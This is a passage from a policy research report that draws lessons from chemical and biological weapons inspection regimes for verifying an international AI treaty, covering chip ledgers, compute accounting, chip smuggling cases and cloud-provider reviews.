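These companies had not learned from dealing with other regulators what a treaty inspector was entitled to see. Officials described the problem in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the record of a September 2000 hearing. The inspectors had already carried out more than 200 inspections in other countries, and sometimes asked for more than the treaty allowed. In a couple of cases, a company was about to answer when a government escort stepped in and suggested another way to satisfy the inspector. For example, if an inspector asked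 to examine a certain pipe, the company might offer records of what flowed through it. The companies coped well, but the escorts and the practice visits organized by the Commerce Department deserve much of the credit.

The industry's complaints have since become milder. In a statement to the treaty's members, ICCA (2023), the international council of chemical associations, objected that inspectors kept returning to plants that had already performed well, but it did not ask for an end to routine inspections. An inspectorate that promised fewer visits to plants with good records would show violators where they were less likely to be caught, even though a company might reasonably expect its good record to earn it fewer visits.

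### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union and Iraq both broke it and disguised weapons work as commercial activity. In September 1994, the members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would help show whether countries were complying. The group met 24 times between 1995 and 2001. The number of disputed passages in the draft peaked at 3,200 in November 1998.

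The draft had three main parts. Each year, countries would declare the plants and laboratories that could most easily be misused. Inspectors could investigate a suspected violation at any site, as in a CWC challenge inspection. They might also visit declared sites when no violation was suspected, and this was the part governments and companies disagreed about.

Biological plants were harder to inspect than chemical plants. Tucker estimates that a few kilograms of dried anthrax would make an effective weapon, and that a 50-liter fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Vaccine makers, breweries and yogurt factories use much the same equipment. The Commerce Department's Roger Majak told the House Committee on Government Reform that a modern biological plant can sterilize itself within hours. Inspectors also cannot apply the material balance they use at chemical plants, because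 microbes multiply, so what leaves the plant need not match what came in.

### The claim that good manufacturing practice was enough

Drug regulators enforce good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on records, cleanliness and quality control. In August 2000, the trade magazine BioPharm published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, in which drug-industry representatives and arms-control advocates (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues) set out what they could agree on. In a sidebar, Penny Cass reported a more hopeful claim by J.P. Robinson, who had written about what chemical inspections implied for the drug industry.

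Robinson argued that a factory regularly inspected for good manufacturing practice (GMP) was unlikely to pose a risk because it would find it hard to make a banned product in secret. Regulators in different countries applied similar standards, so the argument also covered plants outside the United States. Cass concluded that companies might face a few new rules or inspections, but could probably comply with the Biological Weapons Convention largely by continuing to follow GMP.

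The practical part of this claim has good support. CSIS's industry veterans designed a five-day inspection for checking compliance with the BWC and found 16 similarities with an FDA inspection. In both, inspectors tour the plant with an escort, take a sample of the final product, question managers and ordinary staff, and discuss a draft report with the company. Where the two differed, the treaty inspection was usually gentler:

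| | FDA inspection | Proposed BWC trial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspectors | The company has no say | The company vets them |
| Sensitive areas | Inspectors can enter the full facility | The company can deny entry, though organizers discourage it |
| Covering equipment | Inspectors do not tolerate it | Allowed, but kept to a minimum |
| Records | Anything in the archive | One year in most cases, never more than three |
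| Usual length | Two or three days | About five days |
| Visitors | Usually two inspectors | Ten or more people, including government escorts |

A factory used to FDA inspections would therefore have had the right records and staff to escort inspectors. But industry veterans chose the terms in the right-hand column, and the terms of a real treaty might have been less favorable to companies.

The claim that such factories posed little risk is weaker. According to CSIS, the FDA checks for other products mainly because they might contaminate the declared one, and is otherwise unconcerned with covert production. It also inspects manufacturing, while the BWC bans developing weapons as well as making them. A clean FDA record shows that a company makes its medicines properly, which is useful evidence of its honesty, but the FDA was not looking for weapons. BWC inspectors would have looked harder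 at where materials went and checked documents, interviews and their own observations against each other for inconsistencies.

Drug companies could also draw the opposite conclusion from Robinson's argument, that if their factories were unlikely to pose a risk, a treaty body had little reason to visit them.

### Why drug makers accepted the harsher inspection

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the leading association of American drug companies, took a similar position. Its executive committee endorsed the aims of the BWC in May 1996. PhRMA accepted annual declarations and challenge inspections, but not routine visits to declared plants. Klotz and colleagues record the same disagreement four years later, when the arms-control advocates thought such visits were essential and the industry thought they would put trade secrets and reputations at risk for too little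 benefit.

Drug companies preferred challenge inspections to routine visits, even though a challenge inspection was more hostile and would take place because a government had accused somebody of making germ weapons. A routine visit would do less harm, but any company could receive one, whereas drug companies did not expect to face a challenge inspection. Tucker writes that the industry assumed no honest commercial plant would ever give a council of governments probable cause to approve one.

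PhRMA also wanted approval to be difficult. The CWC requires a three-quarters vote to stop a challenge inspection, but PhRMA wanted the same share to vote in favor before one could start. From January 1998 the US government proposed a simple majority. The biological treaty's council never came into being, but the CWC's 41 seats show how much the rule matters:

| Rule | How many of 41 members can get an inspection through |
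|---|---|
| CWC: three quarters must vote to stop it | 11, by refusing to vote against it |
| US proposal: a majority must approve it | 21, if everyone votes |
| PhRMA proposal: three quarters must approve it | 31 |

PhRMA's rule could have let 11 governments protect a violator by withholding their votes, whereas the CWC's rule lets 11 governments ensure that an inspection happens. Even so, nobody requested one in the CWC's first 25 years, so the drug companies' expectation was realistic.

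Routine visits would also have been infrequent. Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year worldwide, ten in each of five regional groups. If Western countries had declared 1,000 plants, each plant would have had a 1% chance of a visit in any year. At that rate, the time and expense of hosting visits can hardly explain the industry's opposition.

*Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett, 1998) lists PhRMA's main concerns about inspection as the loss of confidential information, unjustified damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new regulation. PhRMA wanted companies to be presumed innocent and to have the final say on which information was confidential. The worry about reputations was more reasonable for drug companies than for chemical companies. Majak testified that false alarms were much more likely in biology, and a vaccine maker may grow dangerous microbes for legitimate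 reasons.

An AI company could take the same position. It could support inspections when there is strong evidence of a violation, expecting that there would never be such evidence against it, and oppose the routine visits that would bring inspectors into its data centers. A company's support for inspection in principle is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to be inspected.

### Would random visits have missed the violators?

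The US government opposed random visits for its own reasons. It and Japan held that violations were far more likely at secret sites and that a reasonably skilled violator could misuse a declared plant without inspectors noticing, so random visits would burden honest companies and catch almost nobody. Taylor (1999), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, added that a government misusing a declared plant would call the incriminating rooms and documents confidential.

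Britain, most other European countries, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa disagreed. They wanted random visits to check declarations and discourage governments from misusing declared plants. They thought challenge inspections could not do this alone, because governments would find them expensive and politically difficult to start.

Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, made a similar case for inspections in general when he testified in 2000. He argued that people with a cover story tend to make mistakes when questioned on site, though he did not expect inspectors to find a room full of bombs. Declarations also help with undeclared sites, because a country that must list a certain kind of plant would have to explain an unlisted one. A violator would have to spend more on secrecy. Mahley nodded when the subcommittee's chairman summed this up as not doing much but being better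 than nothing.

Inspections in Iraq had already shown that record checks can uncover a biological program. UN inspectors tracked the growth medium that microbes need, because they could not count the microbes entering and leaving a plant. Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported medium, which was strong evidence of large-scale production. Auditors use the same method, but in Iraq it depended on import records and on powers that a defeated country could not refuse. Random visits to declared plants would not have given the inspectors either.

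Random visits cannot find a secret site, as the Americans argued, but they may still be useful, since both the Soviet Union and Iraq had hidden weapons work behind commercial activity. The US government partly accepted this in its January 1998 compromise, which ruled out random visits but would have required countries to accept a reasonable number of visits to clear up errors or omissions in their declarations. PhRMA objected that a hostile state could use even these visits to harass or spy on a company.

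### The visit to Pfizer and the missing trials

In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let one another's officials visit biological sites, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons program. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under this agreement. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, and drug companies became warier of international inspections. The Western governments gained little from the agreement because Russia kept refusing them access to suspicious areas. By 1996 all three countries had abandoned it.

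The chemical industry had learned about inspectors through trials of rules that it had helped to write. The visit to Pfizer, by contrast, was part of a dispute between governments, and the visitors came from a country that had recently admitted to cheating.

Drug companies could have had trial inspections too. Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996, and a 1999 law required the US government to run trial inspections at companies, universities and its own laboratories. At a congressional hearing in September 2000, the Commerce Department said it had almost secured a plant, but the plant had been sold and the new owner was less willing. PhRMA declined to appear at the hearing. CSIS found in 2004 that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had carried out the law.

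A CSIS expert who had worked in the drug industry for 40 years said that companies had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by hosting a trial inspection. The group still wanted trials. Early visits would test the basic method at cooperative plants. In later visits, the company would plant false evidence of weapons work, refuse to provide some documents and close off some rooms to test whether inspectors could detect cheating. An independent observer would watch throughout, and a company employee would sit in on the inspectors' private discussions.

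### The American rejection

In March 2001 the negotiators' chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text, which the United States rejected in July. Mahley told the other governments that the text would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also feared that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack export controls. In December the United States called for the group's mandate to end and proposed mostly voluntary national measures instead.

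CSIS's experts also disliked the draft protocol, which they had graded a D. But they thought governments should repair it and PhRMA should reconsider its opposition to routine inspections.

### Why the outcomes differed

The simplest explanation is that a biological treaty is harder to monitor than a chemical one. Carpenter, who knew the chemical negotiations from the inside, rated the difficulty of monitoring a nuclear treaty at 1, a chemical treaty at 10 to 100, and a biological treaty at 100 to 1,000. These are only his impressions, but the small quantities, ordinary equipment and rapid cleaning involved in biological work all support his ranking. However, Britain faced the same technical problems, and its government still wanted random visits. These problems therefore better explain why the protocol was hard to write than why Washington abandoned it.

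Drug companies also had more to lose than chemical companies. Majak testified that a chemical plant's secret often lies in one catalyst or technique, which the company can fairly easily keep from inspectors, and that much of the rest is already public. A biological company's secret may be the genetic material of a living organism. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin are worth more than $1 billion. An inspector who took a sample would have the genetic material and could grow more of the organism. AI developers have a similar problem, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model.

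FDA inspectors already saw many of the drug companies' secrets. Companies tolerated these inspectors because they were American officials who kept documents confidential, and because a company needs the agency's approval to sell a drug. Companies were most concerned about their secrets when a foreign government might learn them. Nobody ran trials to test whether managed access would protect a biological plant as well as it had protected chemical ones.

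Tucker puts much weight on how the US government treated the two industries. Chemical companies advised its negotiators for years, but the White House largely shut drug companies out until shortly before he wrote. In September 1997 PhRMA had to press the government to adopt any position at all, and officials then produced one without consulting PhRMA. This probably made the industry more hostile, but it cannot fully explain why the government rejected the protocol, because officials later worked closely with the industry. By September 2000 the US position required a vote to approve challenge inspections and excluded random visits, much as PhRMA wanted, and the government still rejected the protocol ten months later.

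The government was also divided. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, while the National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. Their deadlock left American negotiators without a position for three years. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency also had secrets to protect, because inspections might have exposed research on defenses against germ weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes Mahley's later admission that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders. Officials found faults in other countries' proposals, often ones modeled on the CWC, but did not work to develop better ones.

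In 2022 the United States said that BWC members should explore possible verification measures, and the members set up a working group to do so. Biology had not become easier to inspect since 2001, so the change suggests that political choices had mattered then, although agreeing to explore a measure is much easier than accepting inspectors.

An academic study of the 2001 decision holds the government mostly responsible, rather than the drug industry, because any industry will try to limit regulation and the government has to decide whether national security matters more. The study does find that the industry's demands, especially over managed access, helped to weaken the proposed inspections and so added to officials' doubts that they would work. Its conclusion seems fair, particularly as several departments had reasons to oppose the protocol that had nothing to do with Pfizer or PhRMA.

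Long experience of compulsory inspection was clearly not enough to make an industry welcome treaty inspectors. Drug companies did not welcome them, even though the FDA had more access to their factories than treaty inspectors would have had under CSIS's plan. But two cases cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, because the industries also differed in their technology, secrets, part in the negotiations and experience of trials. Familiarity may have helped a little in both industries, and without it drug companies might have opposed challenge inspections too.

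The cases provide even less evidence about whether familiarity makes a company better at hosting inspectors. The protocol never took effect, so no drug factory received a routine visit under it, and GAO did not compare heavily regulated chemical plants with others. Governments could get better evidence about AI companies before any treaty exists. They could hold trial inspections at several data centers, some that have been audited for years and some that have not, and hide a violation at a few of each kind.

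## What checks of declared data centers show about hidden computing

Large AI training runs need chips and electricity, much as Iraq's biological weapons program needed imported growth medium, and purchases of such inputs can expose a violator. To check compliance with an AI treaty, a verifier would have to find unlisted chips, unlisted sites and banned work on listed chips. With good access to the imaginary data center, it could find the fourth hall and perhaps a banned training run, but not the warehouse in another province.

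### Counting chips and chip-hours

Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites immediately if governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would also install cameras to check that no chips left. Later, servers around the world might locate a chip by timing its replies to their signals, because replies take longer to arrive from farther away. This would replace some visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

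Inspectors also need to know what the chips did, and they can use compute accounting to find out. The data center's operator keeps a register of the jobs run there and lets inspectors test it. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left over for a violation.

The imaginary site's 30,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 60 days. Suppose a banned training run needs 10,000 chips for the full 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed 95% of the site's use, only 2.16 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for the run. But twenty sites of this size with the same 5% gap would have 43.2 million unexplained chip-hours in total, enough for three such runs if the developer can spread the work across sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers will be able to do this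 with little loss of efficiency, so its proposals cover small data centers as well as large ones.

Testing the register is the hard part. A verifier could rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results, but would need a data center that both sides trust not to leak the company's secrets. Inferring the type of work from a chip's power use is less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult when a government is trying to mislead the verifier. They prefer to limit how much data can pass in and out of a small group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set up the limit, but would not have to see the company's code.

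### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Severe security problems, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
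| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared jobs explain all the work | Unsolved technical problems, and the analysis needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

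Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. A tap or power meter works only where somebody has installed it, so it would not reveal the warehouse by itself.

Progress on the hardware has been uncertain. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one secure monitoring device in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable network taps, or identifying existing ones, as an open problem.

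Researchers disagree about how soon governments could rely on these checks. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that work without exposing it.

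They also differ on how much states can learn without the other side's help. Baker and colleagues count intelligence work as one of six approaches that could each, if fully developed, verify an agreement alone. The Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that states can see the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing. Intelligence therefore seems more useful for finding an undeclared data center than for checking what a declared one is computing.

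All three works treat chips as a good place to start, but they are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher each contributed to two of them.

### A national chip ledger

A verifier could compare the number of chips that suppliers say they have sent to a country with the number that inspectors count there. If suppliers report 1,000,000 chips and inspectors count 960,000, then 40,000 are missing.

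How alarming this gap is depends on how accurate the count is. Inspectors may count some chips twice, miss others in storage, or misread labels. If these errors have a standard deviation (their typical size) of 10,000 chips, the gap is four standard deviations. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, a shortfall at least that large would occur by accident about once in 30,000 counts. If the standard deviation is 30,000 chips, the same gap is only 1.3 standard deviations, and an honest country would show one at least that large about once in 11 counts.

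With the less accurate count, a government could put 30,000 chips in a secret site the size of the hypothetical data center, and the shortfall would equal one standard deviation of the count's error. A discrepancy that small in the ledger would give inspectors little reason to accuse anyone.

Companies' asset records can help explain a gap. Suppose they show that 15,000 of the missing chips went back to the manufacturer, 8,000 were in transit on the day of the count, and 5,000 went to a scrapyard. The 12,000 chips still unexplained amount to only 1.2 standard deviations, even with the better count, so a gap that had looked like strong evidence of cheating now looks ordinary.

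But a company hiding 5,000 chips could also record them as scrap. To rule this out, inspectors need records from other parties, such as the manufacturer for returned chips, the shipping company for chips in transit and the recycler for scrap. Serial numbers make these comparisons much stronger because inspectors can check what happened to particular chips instead of only comparing totals.

The ledger also fails if a supplier leaves chips out. If a factory secretly makes another 20,000 chips and sends them to the warehouse, neither the suppliers' total nor the inspectors' count includes them, and the gap remains 40,000. The material balance at the chemical plant missed the unrecorded night shifts in the same way. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor chip factories as well as data centers.

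### What smuggling reveals about sales records

A supplier's records may be accurate and still give the wrong idea of where its chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, long denied that smugglers were getting them there. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed the company's position, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

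Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Both statements could be true. Tom's Hardware reports in *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other intermediaries. Nvidia's records can correctly identify the first buyer without showing where the chips are now. Chips also become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers.

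Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. But Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, so ordinary counting errors are unlikely to explain it.

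The difference does not prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to NPR, Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centers. A supplier has no treaty right to insist on access and can only stop selling. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025.

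Even then, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. A verifier who checked only Nvidia's direct sales would have missed these chips.

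The US government had more power to investigate than Nvidia did. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The visit, made with the host state's help, resembled a treaty inspection more than an audit. A criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. McGuire writes that Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, and that investigators still need to establish how many went to each data center.

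Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be valuable if the firm matches serial numbers against every supplier's records. If the firm counts only the chips Megaspeed shows it, the census will have the same weakness as any audit whose scope the client sets.

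A single count may also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then shipped the chips elsewhere. If so, the auditors may have counted correctly on the day. A verifier also has to know that the chips stayed after the visit, and Scher and Thiergart's cameras address this problem.

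Huang said in his written statement to the committee (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) that Nvidia had developed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%.

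An AI treaty would face the same uncertainty. The example's counting error of 30,000 is optimistic for a country that already has hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. It is more realistic for new chips that inspectors track from the factory. Old chips become less useful as better ones replace them, so a ledger could become more reliable over time. But it might be least reliable in the treaty's first years, when governments would have the most reason to doubt each other.

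### Looking for a twenty-first site

Suppose a country declares 20 data centers and inspectors check every chip and job at all of them without error. They still would not know whether there is a twenty-first. Their work may push a violator away from the declared sites, and it shows that any chips missing from the ledger are not at those 20, but it does not show where those chips are.

To find a hidden data center, inspectors need sources other than checks of declared ones. Suppose that in a given year trade records have a 30% chance of exposing the hidden site, whistleblowers have a 20% chance, and satellite images combined with electricity data have a 40% chance. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%.

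The overall chance of detection depends heavily on whether the sources are independent. If half of all possible hiding places were invisible to every source, perhaps because they are inside military bases that already use a lot of power and whose staff are unlikely to talk, the sources would have to find 60%, 40% and 80% of the sites in the other half to keep the same average chances. Together they would find 95% of the sites in that half and none of the others, so the overall chance would fall to about 48%. If instead the two weaker sources found only sites that satellites would have found, the chance would fall to 40%.

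Real sources of evidence often overlap. Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other from evidence of resale inside China. The central estimates were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents. Because some of the same smuggling cases appear in both, their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the evidence were entirely separate.

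Each source may also cover only a small part of the problem. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traveled through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. In a single criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips.

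Sources also raise false alarms. Suppose the country has 2,000 large buildings that could hold a data center but do not, and each source wrongly flags 1% of them. If inspectors follow up every building that any source flags, they will have about 59 false leads and a 66% chance of finding the hidden site. If they wait until two sources agree, they will usually have no false leads, but their chance of finding the site drops to about 21%. These figures again assume independent sources.

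The right rule for which leads to follow depends on how easily inspectors can visit. If each visit requires one government to accuse another, following 59 false leads would be politically impossible, and inspectors would have to accept the lower chance of success. Short visits that need no accusation, like the IAEA's complementary access, would make it practical to follow weaker leads. For AI, a treaty that allowed such visits to undeclared buildings might improve the search more than a somewhat better satellite.

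### What a cloud provider can know about its customers

Even if a verifier found every chip in the country, some of them might be doing banned work for a customer abroad. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott opens the hearing by mentioning reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such a case, the chips are where the ledger says they are. McGuire writes that in November 2026 the US government barred China from renting large quantities of AI chips that it may not buy. To apply such a rule, a cloud provider has to know who its customers really are.

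An honest cloud provider may still not know what a customer is running. In 2025 Microsoft twice reviewed the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud and reached different conclusions.

The first review followed media reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to target civilians or cause harm in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not answer when asked whether it or the outside firm had consulted the military.

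In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid this use, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. By September 25 the review had found evidence that supported parts of the report, including information on the Israeli Ministry of Defense's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some of the ministry's services.

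Microsoft reached this conclusion without opening the military's files, because it had promised customers not to look at their content in such investigations. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access.

The review ended in 2026. Its final findings matched the interim ones, and nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. Microsoft promised stronger checks before signing contracts related to national security, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

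Microsoft probably already had many of the relevant business records during the first review, but the reviewers had no precise allegation to guide their search. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), adds another explanation, which is that the first reviewers got the least information from the employees who knew the most. The two reviews also differed in scope, since the first covered harm in Gaza generally and the second covered specific stored calls. The case is still good evidence that an internal review can miss a violation that the company's records would help confirm.

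An AI inspector would be in a similar position. Bills can show that a customer rented 8,000 chips for two months, but not whether it was training a banned model or a permitted one. A large training run should stand out in the bills, but it is harder to notice if the customer splits the work among several accounts. When Microsoft disabled the Israeli services, it would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to SecurityWeek.

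A treaty could require providers to identify the real customer behind each large account and to report unusually large jobs. It could also require customers to let a verifier test some of their work. Providers would then have to change the privacy promises that prevented Microsoft from looking, and customers with lawful secrets would probably demand technology that reveals only whether a job is permitted.

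### Which audit records would help a search

The records that a company collects for its auditors differ greatly in how much they could contribute:

| Record | What it could add to a search | Outside evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, returns and disposals | Explains or enlarges a gap in the national ledger | Records of suppliers, shippers and recyclers |
| Power bills | Shows electricity use that the declared chips cannot explain | The utility's own meter readings |
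| Job logs | Shows how many chip-hours remain unexplained | Power data and repeated jobs |
| Customer bills and identity checks | Reveals large rentals or linked accounts | Company registers and other providers' bills |
| Lists of landlords and suppliers | Names other places where the company has equipment | Property and electricity records |
| Door-permission approvals, security policies and ISO certificates | Very little | Little that would help |

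The landlords and suppliers listed in a company's audit reports may help inspectors find undeclared data centers. A SOC 2 report describes the landlord's services even when it carves the landlord out. An inspector could ask whether every data center identified this way is on the government's declaration. This would find a site that somebody forgot to declare, or one that the company had disclosed to customers but the government had not declared, though not a warehouse that the company had also kept out of its audit reports.

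Door approvals and security policies show how well a company runs the sites it has chosen to include in an audit. They help an inspector decide how much to trust the company's logs, but could do little more even if they were perfect.

Customer bills are much more useful when someone can combine them. Suppose a customer rents 3,000 chips from each of four cloud companies, using a different name each time, and links the chips for a banned training run. Each company's auditor could examine honest, complete bills and see only a modest-sized customer. Only someone with access to all four sets of bills could notice that the rentals began on the same day and that one parent company paid for them. Auditors owe each client confidentiality and normally may not pool clients' records, so a treaty would have to give an inspectorate that power.
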